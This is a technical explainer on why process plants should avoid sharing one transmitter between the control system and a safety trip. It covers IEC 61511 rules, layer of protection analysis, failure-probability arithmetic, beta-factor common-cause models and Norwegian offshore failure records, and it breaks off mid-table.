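# Shared transmitters between learned process controllers and safety trips

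## Control loops, safety trips and the transmitters they read

Refineries, chemical works and other process plants usually have two automatic systems on the same vessels and pipes. The basic process control system (BPCS), or control system for short, keeps the plant at its intended operating point by moving valves a little at a time. The safety instrumented system (SIS) shuts off a feed or a fuel supply when a quantity such as pressure passes a set limit, to bring the plant to a safe state. Engineers call this automatic shutdown a trip, and years may pass without one.

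The control system and the safety system both depend on transmitters, the field instruments that measure a quantity and send the value on. A separate safety system should still work when the control system has gone wrong, but each part the two share weakens this argument for having one. Sharing a transmitter is tempting because both systems need the same measurement, and a second transmitter costs money to buy, install and test.

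### One pressure signal, two paths

A vessel, for example, should run at 8 bar and must not go above 12. Gas flows in through one pipe and out through another. A hole in the vessel wall, called the process tapping, opens into a narrow tube, called an impulse line or sensing line, which leads to the pressure transmitter. The pressure bends a thin diaphragm inside the transmitter, and the electronics convert the bend into a current between 4 and 20 milliamperes (mA). If the transmitter's range is 0 to 16 bar, each bar adds 1 mA, so zero pressure gives 4 mA, normal running gives 12 mA and the 12-bar limit gives 16 mA.

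The current runs along a pair of wires to the control computer's input card. There it passes through a 250-ohm resistor, so that 12 mA produces 3 volts, and the card converts the voltage back into a number. The controller continually compares that number with its target of 8 bar. If the reading is 8.3, it opens the outlet valve slightly; if the reading is 7.8, it closes the valve slightly.

The trip has much the same structure. A pressure signal reaches an input card on the logic solver, the safety system's own computer, and a short program compares the reading with the limit of 12 bar. If the reading is above the limit, the logic solver cuts the power to a shutdown valve on the inlet pipe, and a spring closes the valve.

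The controller acts on the transmitter's reading, even when it differs from the true pressure. If the transmitter reads 2 bar too low, the controller closes the outlet until the display shows 8 bar, but the vessel is then at 10 bar. If the error grows slowly, which engineers call drift, the controller keeps raising the true pressure while the display stays at 8 bar.

### Where the paths can meet

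In the cleanest design, the control loop and the safety trip share nothing except the vessel. Many plants don't achieve this, and the first place to look for a shared part is the tapping, the hole in the vessel wall through which a transmitter senses pressure. Two transmitters can share one tapping. If dirt or ice then blocks the line, both are cut off from the process, and both may keep sending the pressure trapped in the tube.

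Control Global's *Can the BPCS and the SIS Share an Orifice Flange* (2015), a trade-magazine column, put a version of this problem to several engineers. A reader was measuring flow with an orifice plate, a restriction in the pipe that creates a pressure difference. The automation consultant Béla Lipták accepted a shared plate if the fluid was clean, but wanted separate taps so that a plugged line on the control side could not affect the safety side. Kevin Klein, another of the engineers, was also concerned about the isolation valves, because a careless arrangement lets someone disable both instruments while meaning to work on one. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide *Instrument Sensing Lines* (2020) reports that badly sloped tubing has also contributed to the degradation of safety instruments at American nuclear plants.

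One transmitter can also feed both systems. Dick Caro, answering the same reader in Control Global, explained that the 4–20 mA current can run through both input cards in series, each with its own 250-ohm resistor. (In parallel, the current would split and each card would read wrongly.) The wiring is simple, but both readings then depend on a single diaphragm and a single pair of wires. A broken wire is easy to detect because the current falls to zero, below the 4 mA that represents zero pressure. A transmitter stuck at 12 mA is harder to detect because both systems receive a reading that looks normal.

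Further along the signal path, the control and safety systems may share an input card, or one may receive the reading from the other over a data link. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017), guidance from an industry body for functional safety, describes a range of designs. In the least integrated, the control and safety computers have no connection. More integrated designs use a simple data link, then a common network, then a common engineering workstation. In the most integrated, both programs run in the same logic solver. The association found that networked designs were becoming more common and that fully combined ones were still rare.

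The workstation is easy to overlook because it doesn't measure anything. Engineers use it to enter the range of each transmitter and the limit of each trip. If someone enters a range of 0 to 10 bar in both the control and safety systems when the transmitters' actual range is 0 to 16 bar, a true pressure of 12 bar appears as 7.5 bar in both, even though every transmitter is working correctly. Access protection on the safety settings helps, and The 61508 Association expects a shared workstation to have it. The association also notes that control programs change far more often than safety programs, so a shared workstation is used frequently.

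Calibration can introduce the same error into a control transmitter and a trip transmitter that share no hardware. If a technician checks both against the same inaccurate reference gauge, the two instruments will agree with each other and both be wrong. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, British guidance for petrol depots, lists incorrect calibration of level instruments among the human errors that can lead to an overflowing tank.

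### How engineers rate a trip

Most of the vocabulary comes from two standards published by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). IEC 61508 is the general standard for any electrical, electronic or programmable system that carries out a safety function. IEC 61511 applies it to the process industries, including chemicals, oil and gas, paper, food and non-nuclear power. The first part of IEC 61511, IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), covers a trip from sensor to valve and from first concept to decommissioning. It also restricts the sharing of parts between control and safety systems, with exceptions.

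The full set that IEC (2026) issued in February still contains the 2016 text, with an amendment from 2017. Voting on the third edition of the general standard's first part closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). According to the scope published by IEC (2026), the new edition includes a clarification on artificial intelligence as a class of software.

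A demand is a plant condition in which the trip has to act, such as the pressure reaching 12 bar in the example. A dangerous failure impedes or disables the safety action, and IEC adds that a failure is dangerous only in relation to a particular trip. A transmitter that reads too low disables a high-pressure trip, but the same fault is a nuisance for a low-pressure trip on the same vessel because it shuts the plant down for no reason.

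Some dangerous failures are obvious or set off a diagnostic alarm. Dangerous undetected failures are more troublesome because they disable the trip and stay hidden until a test or a demand. Trips are prone to these failures because their valves normally sit idle. A stuck control valve soon upsets the plant and somebody notices, but a stuck shutdown valve looks the same as a working one until it has to move.

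Plants therefore run periodic proof tests to find hidden faults. A technician might isolate the transmitter from the vessel, use a hand pump to raise its pressure past 12 bar and check whether the shutdown valve closes. This test covers only what lies downstream of the pump, so it would not detect a plugged tapping.

The interval between tests largely decides how far anyone can rely on the trip. Say that its parts together suffer λ dangerous undetected failures a year and that the plant tests it every T years. A fault can arise at any moment between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval, and the trip is out of action for a fraction of the time equal to roughly

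PFD ≈ λ × T / 2

where PFD, the probability of failure on demand, is the average chance that the trip does not work when it is needed. With one hidden failure per hundred years and a yearly test, the PFD is 0.01 × 1 / 2 = 0.005. Testing every four years raises it to 0.02. The approximation holds while λ × T is small, and it assumes that the test finds every fault.

The standards sort trips by PFD into safety integrity levels (SILs):

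| Level | PFD | A demand gets past the trip about once in |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 demands |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 demands |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 demands |

SIL 4 is the highest level that IEC 61511 recognises. The trip above falls in the SIL 2 band when tested yearly and in the SIL 1 band when tested every four years. To meet a level, a trip must have a low enough PFD and also satisfy the standards' rules for design and management. The level a vessel needs depends on the risk at its plant, and the IEC does not prescribe it.

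### Multiplying the layers

To work out the level, engineers commonly use layer of protection analysis (LOPA). According to AIChE, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, companies developed it in the 1990s as a streamlined method that works in orders of magnitude. The analyst picks an accident and estimates how often some initiating event would start it. The next step is to list the protection layers that could stop it and multiply:

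accident frequency = initiating frequency × PFD of layer 1 × PFD of layer 2 × …

Suppose the initiating event is a control system failure that raises the pressure in the vessel. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* gives one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or about 0.088 a year, as the lowest rate an analyst may claim for a control system that does not conform to IEC 61511. A good operating record does not justify claiming a lower rate. Suppose also that the first protection layer is an operator who responds to a separate high-pressure alarm, with a PFD of 0.1, and the second is the trip, with its PFD of 0.005. The accident rate is then 0.088 × 0.1 × 0.005, or about 0.000044 a year, which is one accident in roughly 23,000 years.

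Three fairly ordinary pieces of equipment achieve that figure only if they fail independently. Multiplying their failure probabilities is valid only if the failure of one layer does not make the next more likely to fail. IEC calls events A and B dependent when the probability of both together is greater than P(A) × P(B).

Suppose the controller, the alarm and the trip all read one transmitter, and one control failure in ten begins with that transmitter reading too low. Such failures happen about 0.0088 times a year. In each one, the alarm stays silent and the trip receives a normal pressure reading, so both PFDs are effectively 1. The accident frequency is then about 0.0088 a year, or once in 114 years, which is about 200 times the first estimate. The one-in-ten share is invented for the example, but even a much smaller share would give an accident frequency far above the first estimate.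 A spring-loaded relief valve would still count as a layer, because the gas pushes it open and it reads no transmitter.

The method's rules are meant to prevent this mistake. The British Health and Safety Laboratory (HSL, 2016) describes them as a guard against dependent failures. In the simplest form of the analysis, which *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* applies, a protection layer gets no separate credit if it shares a sensor with the initiating event or with another layer. More detailed versions accept "sufficient" independence, provided the analyst studies how each element can fail.

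*A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined in detail seven analyses that fuel depot operators had submitted to the British safety regulator. Some treated dependencies between initiating events and protection layers inconsistently. Some also split an initiating event into components and assumed, perhaps wrongly, that the components were independent, which could make the event look unrealistically rare.

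### Redundancy and models

Separate transmitters can still fail together. A common-cause failure is the failure of two or more components from one shared cause, such as frost, corrosion or a design error. Control Engineering's *Safety instrumented systems* illustrates this with a deliberately simple calculation, in which a transmitter has a 0.01 risk of failure and its impulse line has a 0.005 risk of plugging. The total risk is 0.015 with one transmitter, 0.0051 with two and 0.0050 with three. Adding transmitters doesn't reduce the plugging risk, because the same dirty fluid eventually plugs every line. For real equipment, analysts usually use a shortcut called the beta factor, the assumed fraction of a component's failures that also affect its partners.

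Plants that install three transmitters often use two-out-of-three (2oo3) voting, in which the trip acts when at least two readings are past the limit, so that one bad instrument can neither block a shutdown nor cause a needless one. A controller can use the middle value of the same three readings, a method called median selection. Sensor diversity goes further by using instruments that differ in physical principle or make, or that measure different quantities. For critical services, Lipták, in Control Global, would supplement the orifice plate with a Coriolis meter, which senses flow by its effect on a vibrating tube.

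A soft sensor is a software model that can replace an instrument by estimating a quantity from other measurements, such as a product's composition from temperatures and pressures. It may look like an extra source of information while relying on a transmitter that the trip already uses.

A learned controller is a controller or optimizer whose behaviour comes from training on data or in simulation. A conventional pressure loop has one input and a few settings that an engineer can read, whereas a learned controller may take in dozens of measurements. Its response to a false measurement depends on what its training contained.

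Nuclear regulators had described the central problem by the early 1980s. NRC (1983) stated a condition for sharing a sensing line between ordinary control and reactor protection: a failure of the line should not both put the plant in a state that calls for protection and keep a protection channel from acting properly. The same problem arises with any shared transmitter, and with separate transmitters that go wrong together, because wrong measurements can both create the demand and disable the trip.

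## One transmitter used for both control and shutdown

When a single transmitter feeds both the control system and the trip, a fairly mild fault can cause an accident. The transmitter only has to keep sending believable readings that are no longer accurate. Kenexis, a consultancy that designs and analyses safety systems for process plants, gives the example of a fired heater.

### A flow reading that freezes

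A fired heater is a furnace in which burners heat liquid flowing through tubes. The flow keeps the tube metal from getting too hot. If the flow stops while the burners stay lit, a tube can overheat and burst, spilling its contents into the fire. In a podcast on IEC 61511, Ed Marszal, the president of Kenexis, explains that the danger depends on what the tubes contain. If they contain water, a burst may do little more than damage equipment. In a refinery hydrocracker, the tubes can hold hydrogen, hydrocarbons and toxic hydrogen sulphide at more than 1,000 psi (about 70 bar), and a burst could easily kill someone. Heaters therefore usually have a trip that shuts off the fuel gas when the flow is too low.

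Mike Boudreaux of Emerson, a supplier of automation equipment, relays Marszal's account of an accident at a refinery in a cold region. The flow controller and the low-flow trip on a heater shared one flow transmitter. The insulation fell off, the fluid in the impulse lines froze and the reading stuck. An operator later lowered the flow set point, the controller's target. The controller shut the valve completely and the trip did not act. The tubes overheated and there was an explosion.

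Even a small change of target could close the valve. Suppose, for example, that the flow reading has frozen at 100 cubic metres an hour, the trip cuts off the fuel below 40, and the operator sets the target to 90. The controller begins to close the valve because the reading is 10 above the target. In a healthy loop the reading would soon fall to 90 and the valve would stop moving, but here the reading stays at 100. Most industrial controllers have integral action, which keeps moving the valve as long as any difference remains, so even a difference of 10 eventually closes it. If the valve starts 60% open and closes by 5 percentage points a minute, it is shut in 12 minutes. The true flow drops below 40 on the way, but the trip still receives 100 and leaves the fuel on.

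For the example to work, the frozen reading must be above the set point, so that the valve closes, and above the trip point, so that the heater keeps running. Boudreaux's version has this order right, but Kenexis's own short version puts the set point above the frozen reading, which would open the valve and send more liquid through the tubes.

The heater had lost its low-flow trip as soon as the lines froze. If the feed pump had failed that day, the trip would not have acted then either. Lowering the set point then made the controller stop the flow, because it was using the same frozen reading.

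### A level reading stuck high

Another example from Kenexis doesn't require anyone to change a set point. A vessel holds liquid with pressurised gas above it, and the liquid leaves through a valve near the bottom. The liquid keeps the gas away from the outlet, but if the level falls too far, gas escapes into the downstream equipment, which may be too weak for the pressure. Engineers call this gas blow-by, and a low-level trip is there to prevent it.

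Suppose the set point is 50% of the level range, the trip acts at 20% and the transmitter sticks at 52%. The controller opens the outlet valve a little to bring the level down. The reading doesn't move, so the controller opens the valve further. The vessel drains past 50%, then past 20%, and gas reaches the outlet while the controller and the trip both still receive 52%.

The level in a working vessel always fluctuates a little, so a reading that freezes will usually freeze slightly above or below the set point. That small difference determines whether the controller drains or fills the vessel. If the reading had stuck at 48%, the controller would have closed the outlet and filled the vessel. The low-level trip would not have been needed, but a high-level trip on the same transmitter would have failed to activate.

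Valves can cause the same problem. Kenexis describes a vessel where one outlet valve both controls the level and closes on a low-level trip. If the valve sticks open and the inflow drops, the level falls, and the trip then signals the same stuck valve to close. Steve Gandy, in *Why sharing components between SIS BPCS is not a good idea*, reports that the consultancy exida has often found plants sharing the valve this way.

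### A reading that drifts

A stuck reading can cause an accident within minutes or hours. Drift is slower, and the equations show why neither system reacts to it. Let x be the true pressure in a vessel, b the transmitter's error and y the reading it sends:

y = x + b

The controller adjusts the outlet valve until the reading equals the set point r. Putting y = r into the equation gives

x = r − b

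The controller turns any error in the reading y into an equal and opposite error in the true pressure. The trip receives the same reading, which equals the set point r for as long as the controller can hold it there, whatever the true pressure is.

In this example, the set point is 28.0 bar, the trip point is 29.0 bar and the design limit is 30.0 bar, and the reading drifts low by 0.1 bar a month. After t months the error is b = −0.1t, and the true pressure is 28.0 + 0.1t. The last column below gives the true pressure at which the trip would act in a sudden upset, which is 29.0 − b.

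| Month | Error (bar) | True pressure (bar) | Reading in both systems (bar) | Trip would act at (bar) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 28.0 | 28.0 | 29.0 |
| 5 | −0.5 | 28.5 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| 10 | −1.0 | 29.0 | 28.0 | 30.0 |
| 15 | −1.5 | 29.5 | 28.0 | 30.5 |
| 20 | −2.0 | 30.0 | 28.0 | 31.0 |

The true pressure passes the trip point in month 10 and the design limit in month 20, while the display shows 28.0 bar throughout. If the outlet suddenly blocked in month 10, the true pressure would have to reach 30.0 bar before the trip acted. After that month, the trip cannot keep the vessel below its design limit, whatever causes the upset.

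A low reading makes the controller raise the pressure and also delays the high-pressure trip. A high reading makes the controller lower the pressure and would delay a low-pressure trip. Whenever the controller and the trip use the same reading, an error that disables the trip also pushes the process towards the condition the trip is meant to prevent. The same drift in a transmitter used only by the trip would weaken the protection, but it would not raise the pressure.

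A proof test can catch drift in time if the plant does it often enough. After six months, a technician who applies a known pressure will find the reading 0.6 bar low, and correcting it brings the vessel back from 28.6 to 28.0 bar. With yearly tests, the vessel spends two months above its trip point and peaks at 29.2 bar. With tests every two years, the vessel passes its limit four months before the test. A set point nearer the limit would leave less time to catch the drift.

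The technician also has to note the pressure at which the trip acts, which in month 12 is 30.2 bar instead of 29.0. If the technician only pumps until the shutdown valve closes and then ticks a box, the transmitter passes despite the error.

Testing protects much less against the frozen heater line, because the line can be clear at the autumn test, then freeze in January and cause an explosion the same day.

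A separate trip transmitter would help in both examples. Call its error c. Its reading z is then

z = x + c = r − b + c

If c is zero, z rises with the true pressure and reaches 29.0 in month 10, so the trip shuts the plant down with 1 bar to spare. Operators could also set an alarm for when the two readings differ by 0.5 bar, which would alert them to the drift in month 5. In the heater, a second flow transmitter with unfrozen lines would register the falling flow, and the trip would cut the fuel.

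But z depends on the difference between the two transmitters' errors. If both drift low at the same rate, c equals b and z stays at 28.0, just like the first reading. The second transmitter helps only to the extent that its error differs from the first one's.

### What IEC 61511 requires

The rules on separation are less strict than their reputation suggests. The first edition of IEC 61511-1 (IEC, 2003) became the American standard ANSI/ISA-84.00.01 in 2004. The United States adopted the 2016 edition as ANSI/ISA-61511-1 (ISA, 2018). Clauses 11.2.9 and 11.2.10, which matter most for shared transmitters, kept their numbers in the 2016 edition, but IEC reworded 11.2.10.

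If a plant's control system is not built to IEC 61511, clause 11.2.4 requires it to be separate and independent from the safety system, but only so far as sharing would compromise the safety system's integrity. A note lets the control system use safety devices if the designer can show that a control failure does not compromise the trip. Marszal, who helped write the rules as a member of the American standards committee, describes this in a review for Kenexis as backpedalling from the complete separation the committee had just demanded.

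Clause 11.2.9 requires designers to consider every aspect of independence and dependence between the safety system, the control system and the other protection layers, but it gives no test for how much dependence is too much.

Under clause 11.2.10 of the 2003 edition of IEC 61511-1, a plant may not use a trip's device for control if the device's failure would make the control function fail and so cause a demand on the trip. The 2016 edition, as extracted in *BPCS Requirements* on Scribd, instead bans sharing a device whose failure may cause "both a demand on the SIF and a dangerous failure of the SIF". SIF stands for safety instrumented function, IEC's term for a trip. Both editions make an exception if an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable.

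The 2016 wording describes the heater and the level vessel more exactly. The 2003 text mentioned only the demand, with a note explaining that the trip might be unable to respond. Read literally, the 2016 rule is also slightly narrower, because it excludes a shared device whose failure causes a demand but leaves the trip working.

Other clauses, numbered 9.4 and 9.5 in the 2003 edition and 9.3 and 9.4 in the 2016 edition, deal with dependence between whole protection layers. The current 9.4 requires designers to assess common-cause and other dependent failures among the protection layers and between them and the control system. The likelihood of these failures must be low compared with the protection the layers have to provide. The assessment can be qualitative unless the required risk reduction is above 10,000.

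Clause 9.3 limits how far a plant can count its ordinary control system as a protection layer. The plant may credit each such layer with reducing the risk by a factor of 10 at most. It may count two of these layers against an accident, or only one if a control failure starts the accident. The layers must be independent of each other and of the initiating failure.

Marszal applies this to a heater in the Kenexis podcast. Many plants program the control system to turn the burners down to a small flame when the flow is low, which avoids a long restart. They may also have a high tube temperature alarm. The plant can count both as safeguards if a pump fails, but only one if the flow control loop fails. In practice that has to be the temperature alarm, because the burner action usually depends on the same flow transmitter as the loop. If a failed sensor caused the low flow, Marszal says, "you can't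 magically expect that transmitter to start working again".

In its guidance on the first edition, IEC warns that sensors shared by the control and safety systems are very likely to introduce common-cause failures. It recommends placing the two systems' measurement connections as far apart as accuracy and response time allow. Using transmitters from different manufacturers helps, but less if both connect to the process in the same way.

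These clauses apply to the device regardless of the type of controller, so a learned controller that reads the trip's transmitter falls under 11.2.10 just as a simple pressure loop does. IEC (2003) mentions artificial intelligence elsewhere. When a plant selects a logic solver for a SIL 2 trip based on its operating record, the assessment has to show that the logic solver doesn't use artificial intelligence.

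### Sharing where control cannot create the demand

The ban does not apply to some shared transmitters. Kenexis gives the example of a trip against backflow, where the process fluid runs backwards through the feed line. The plant used its flow transmitters for both flow control and this trip. The team that assessed the trip found no failure of the flow control loop that could lead to dangerous backflow. Only a failure of the charge pump, which pushes the feed into the process, could cause it.

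This is plausible because neither a high nor a low fault in the flow reading reverses the flow. When the reading sticks too high, the controller closes the feed valve, which stops forward flow and obstructs reverse flow. When the reading sticks too low, the controller opens the valve, and the running pump sends more liquid forwards.

A stuck transmitter still disables the backflow trip, but it does not cause the pump to fail, so the accident rate can be calculated as usual by multiplying the pump's failure rate by the trip's PFD. If the pump fails once in ten years and the PFD is 0.005, the accident rate is 0.0005 a year, or once in 2,000 years. The plant could expect a lower accident rate if it tested the trip more often.

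The conclusion depends on what the controller does with the reading. If the plant later used the same flow signal to slow or stop the charge pump, a false reading might create the demand after all, and the team would have to repeat its work. More generally, plants can review control-system changes for their effect on future demands on a trip, according to a note in the 2016 extracts on Scribd.

### When a failure is also a demand

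For the heater and the level vessel, the plant has to use the exception in 11.2.10 and show that the risk is acceptable. Kenexis argues that the usual PFD calculation is the wrong way to show this, because it assumes that the event requiring the trip is unrelated to any failure of the trip itself. With a single shared transmitter, one fault can both cause that event and disable the trip.

IEC divides safety functions into demand mode and continuous mode. A demand-mode function acts only occasionally and is measured by its probability of failure on demand (PFD). A continuous-mode function has to work all the time and is measured by its number of dangerous failures per hour. In continuous mode, SIL 1 means between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, and each higher level is ten times stricter. In its guidance, IEC recommends continuous mode where demands come more than about once a year.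 It regards continuous functions whose failure creates an immediate hazard as rare, and suggests burner control or turbine speed control as possible examples.

Kenexis puts the shared transmitter in the same group. If one failure can cause the accident, the plant has to show that the device's dangerous failure rate is lower than the tolerable accident rate. Kenexis adds that the comparison should cover the whole loop attached to the device.

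The choice of mode greatly affects the calculated accident rate. The trip rated earlier has 0.01 dangerous undetected failures a year and a PFD of 0.005 when tested yearly. This example assumes that all of those failures are in its transmitter. With 0.088 control failures a year, the demand-mode calculation gives 0.088 × 0.005 = 0.00044 accidents a year, or about one in 2,300 years. If control and trip share the transmitter, and each dangerous transmitter failure also starts the hazard, the accident rate is 0.01 a year, or one in 100 years. A monthly test would cut the first rate by a factor of 12 but hardly change the second, because a stuck reading would usually cause an accident before the next test.

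If the plant tolerates one such accident in 10,000 years, the transmitter can fail dangerously at most 0.0001 times a year, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ times an hour. That is close to the strict end of the SIL 3 band, and the transmitter in the example fails dangerously 100 times too often. IEC warns against using the test interval or the demand rate to convert an hourly failure rate into a PFD, because the plant could then specify too weak a trip.

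IEC lets analysts take other protection layers into account when they set the required failure rate. In the example, an independent relief valve that fails on one demand in 100 would reduce the accident rate from 0.01 a year to 0.0001, which just meets the target. A relief valve works for a pressure vessel, but it doesn't protect a heater tube that has lost its flow, because venting pressure doesn't cool the metal.

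Continuous mode also changes what a plant must do when it discovers a fault. In demand mode, a plant may keep running while it repairs a trip's only transmitter, provided that other measures give equal protection during the repair. In continuous mode, the first edition requires an action that achieves or maintains a safe state. The plant must detect the fault and complete the action in less time than the accident takes to develop. A heater with one shared flow transmitter might therefore have to shut down whenever diagnostics find a dangerous fault in the transmitter, which makes sharing less convenient.

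Kenexis asks for more than the text of 11.2.10, which requires "an analysis" but does not prescribe a method. Kenexis explicitly rejects a meeting of experienced engineers as sufficient, though a company might argue that it is. The note to the clause supports Kenexis on the main point, because it links the added risk to the shared device's dangerous failure rate and calls for analysis to ensure that this rate is low enough. When a stuck reading quickly causes an accident, that rate seems to be the only thing one could compare. For slow drift, the continuous-mode test is somewhat too pessimistic, because a plant that tests every six months will correct many drifts before they matter.

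### The case for buying a second transmitter

Boudreaux notes that sharing a transmitter saves the price of an instrument, reduces wiring, simplifies piping and sometimes means fewer small leaks to the air. But in his view, layer of protection analysis often cannot handle shared devices, so the plant needs something like a Markov model, which calculates how likely each combination of working and failed parts is over time. That analysis can cost more than the plant saves on equipment, although a company can often reuse the work for similar cases.

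Kenexis concludes that plants should normally install separate hardware. In its experience, the extra hardware costs less than the analysis and gives the plant another working instrument. Kenexis sells such analyses, so it would earn more by recommending them. It also thinks many practitioners could not do the calculation properly.

Other sources give similar advice. GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification*, a book chapter on these calculations, says the work usually ends in complete separation, though a strong justification can make the effort worthwhile. Jenkins and Goble (2016), in *Single BMS White Paper*, describe a simple rule that the same equipment should not be used for both control and automatic protection of a quantity. They explain that such rules exist so that less experienced designers can avoid a detailed analysis. Len Laskowski, whom Boudreaux consulted, does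 not rule out sharing but would probably want at least three transmitters before considering it.

The strict position seems right for a single transmitter on a dangerous process. An engineer who wants to share it has to prove an unusually low failure rate, find independent protection elsewhere or show that no control failure can create the need for a shutdown. Fitting a second transmitter is usually easier. It would probably have prevented the refinery explosion, provided the second transmitter's impulse lines had kept their insulation.

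That last condition is a real limitation, because a cold night can freeze two sets of impulse lines as easily as one.

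## What offshore failure records show about common causes

Engineers usually use the beta factor, β, to estimate how often separate transmitters fail together. This single number has to cover frozen lines, bad calibration, design errors and every other shared cause. For years the oil industry took its values of β mostly from expert judgement and from nuclear plants. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (2015), Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, in a team led by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, instead counted failures at working oil and gas installations. They suggested a β of 15% for transmitters, compared with the 6% previously given in the Norwegian industry's data handbook.

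### How the beta factor works

K. N. Fleming introduced the model in 1975, and it is perhaps the most common one across industries, according to Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*. It starts from λ, the rate at which one sensor suffers dangerous undetected failures, and splits it in two:

λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

(1 − β)λ is the rate of failures that disable only one sensor, and βλ is the rate of failures from a shared cause, which disable every sensor in the group at once. With a β of 10%, one failure in ten disables the whole group.

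For a single sensor the split makes no difference. If τ is the time between proof tests, the sensor's PFD is still about λτ/2.

With three sensors and 2oo3 voting, the trip fails when two sensors have failed. Ignoring shared causes, the probability that a given sensor has failed by time t after the last test is about λt, and the probability that a given pair has failed is about (λt)². The average of (λt)² over the test interval τ is (λτ)²/3. There are three possible pairs, so the trip's average probability of failure is about (λτ)².

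Squaring the single-sensor PFD gives (λτ)²/4 for each pair, which is too low. The 61508 Association's *Reliability* attributes the difference to testing all the sensors at the same time. Each sensor is probably working just after a test and becomes more likely to have failed as the next test approaches, so the sensors are all most likely to be in a failed state at the same time.

Adding the shared causes gives

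PFD ≈ ((1 − β)λτ)² + βλτ/2

The term βλτ/2 is the PFD of a single sensor that fails at the rate βλ. Voting can't reduce it, because in this model a shared cause makes all the sensors fail together. It is usually the larger of the two terms, since λτ is small and its square is much smaller. It exceeds the other term once β is above roughly 2λτ, a threshold below 1% for a good transmitter tested yearly.

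### Choosing a value for β

IEC 61508-6, the part of the general standard that shows how to apply it, has a checklist of 37 questions for estimating β. The questions cover the separation between the sensors, their diversity, the plant's experience with the design, its procedures and training, and the environment. Each "yes" earns points in two columns, and a table converts the total into a β between 1% and 10% for sensors and valves, or between 0.5% and 5% for logic solvers. An older checklist that Humphreys published in 1987 could give values as high as 30%.

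Rausand and Lundteigen complain that even designers find many of the IEC checklist's questions hard to answer, such as whether all devices are "conservatively rated". They add that the points look somewhat arbitrary and that IEC doesn't explain them. They also object that improving the answers to one or two questions usually leaves β unchanged, which gives plant owners little reason to fix anything.

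The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) reports that people typically use the most pessimistic common-cause values without a proper evaluation. For sensors, that value is 10%. Judging by the Norwegian records, this may be more accurate than the result of a carefully completed checklist. Hauge and colleagues concluded that even 10% might be too low for some installations and several types of equipment.

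The analyst must then adjust β for the voting scheme. There are more ways to lose two sensors out of three than two out of two, so IEC multiplies β by 1.5 for 2oo3 voting. The 61508 Association works through an example with three pressure transmitters, each tested yearly and with a λ of 5×10⁻⁷ per hour. Raising β from 10% to 15% increases the transmitters' PFD from 2.4×10⁻⁴ to 3.4×10⁻⁴.

Norwegian analysts often use another method, PDS, named after the Norwegian for "reliability of computer-based safety systems". *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues, 2010) presents the PDS treatment of common causes as an answer to weaknesses in the IEC standards. It also stresses that the results are a basis for comparing designs, not true values.

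In PDS, β has a narrower meaning. If one transmitter has failed, β is the probability that one particular partner has failed with it. If two have failed together, the method assumes a 50% chance that the third has failed too, a figure that rests on expert judgement. Writing Q for λτ/2, the sum for 2oo3 voting is

- all three transmitters fail together: 0.5βQ
- exactly two fail together, in any of three pairs: 3 × 0.5βQ = 1.5βQ
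- total: 2βQ

So the PDS factor for 2oo3 voting is 2.0, compared with 1.5 for IEC and 1 for the plain formula. For the three pressure transmitters above, a β of 10% gives a PFD of 2.3×10⁻⁴ with the plain formula, 3.4×10⁻⁴ with IEC's factor and 4.6×10⁻⁴ with the PDS factor. A β taken from a Norwegian source is therefore a value for a pair, and using it unadjusted in the plain formula for three sensors gives a PFD that is too low by the PDS method.

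### Six installations and 12,000 notifications

Hauge and colleagues reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications, the short records that staff enter when equipment has a fault or needs attention. The notifications covered three to four years at six Norwegian installations, some offshore and some on land. The researchers met with each installation's automation, process and mechanical staff for three to five days to go through the notifications one at a time. Together they classified each fault as safe, dangerous but detected by diagnostics, or dangerous and undetected. The researchers then looked for undetected failures with a shared cause.

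Failures of similar components counted as a common-cause event only if they had the same root cause and staff discovered them in the same round of tests, or at about the same time in operation. The components did not have to belong to the same trip.

| Transmitters | Number installed | Dangerous undetected failures | Failures in common-cause events | Common-cause events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 346 | 54 | 13 | 3 |
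| Pressure | 917 | 44 | 13 | 4 |
| Temperature | 369 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Flow | 114 | 11 | 6 | 2 |
| All | 1,746 | 112 | 32 | 9 |

The suggested β values for shutdown valves, relief valves, fire dampers, and gas and fire detectors also rose, each to at least double its value in the 2013 handbook.

Staff at the installations had missed many of the patterns. In some cases, several alarms or a series of tests had shown the same type of failure, but nobody had registered it as a common-cause failure. The notifications often left out the reason for a failure, and some recorded little more than that the part had been replaced. The meetings filled some of these gaps, but a few events in the table still have no known cause.

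### Why β is not simply 32 out of 112

Dividing 32 by 112 gives 29%, almost twice the value that Hauge and colleagues suggested. But β describes sensors that back each other up, and the notifications show which failures had a common cause without showing which transmitters backed each other up. For example, one event disabled nine level transmitters, and it is unlikely that all nine served one trip.

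The researchers tried three estimates, and the level transmitters illustrate how they differ. Forty-one failures happened singly, one event disabled nine transmitters, and two other events disabled two each.

The simplest way to estimate β is to count every failure in a common-cause event, which gives 13/54, or 24%. This estimate is too high if many of the transmitters belonged to different trips.

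Another way to estimate β is to count each event as the loss of one pair. The three events then count as six failures, and β is 6/(41 + 6), or 13%. This estimate is probably too low, because an event that disabled nine transmitters counts the same as one that disabled two.

The last estimate asks what share of a failed transmitter's neighbours failed with it. Hauge and colleagues assumed that each transmitter belonged to a group of nine, the size of the largest event, and so had eight neighbours. For the nine that failed together, the share is 8/8. For the four in the two small events it is 1/8, and for the 41 single failures it is zero. The average over all 54 is

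(9 × 1 + 4 × 1/8 + 41 × 0) / 54 = 9.5/54 ≈ 18%

| Estimate of β | Level | Pressure | Temperature and flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every failure in an event | 24% | 30% | 43% |
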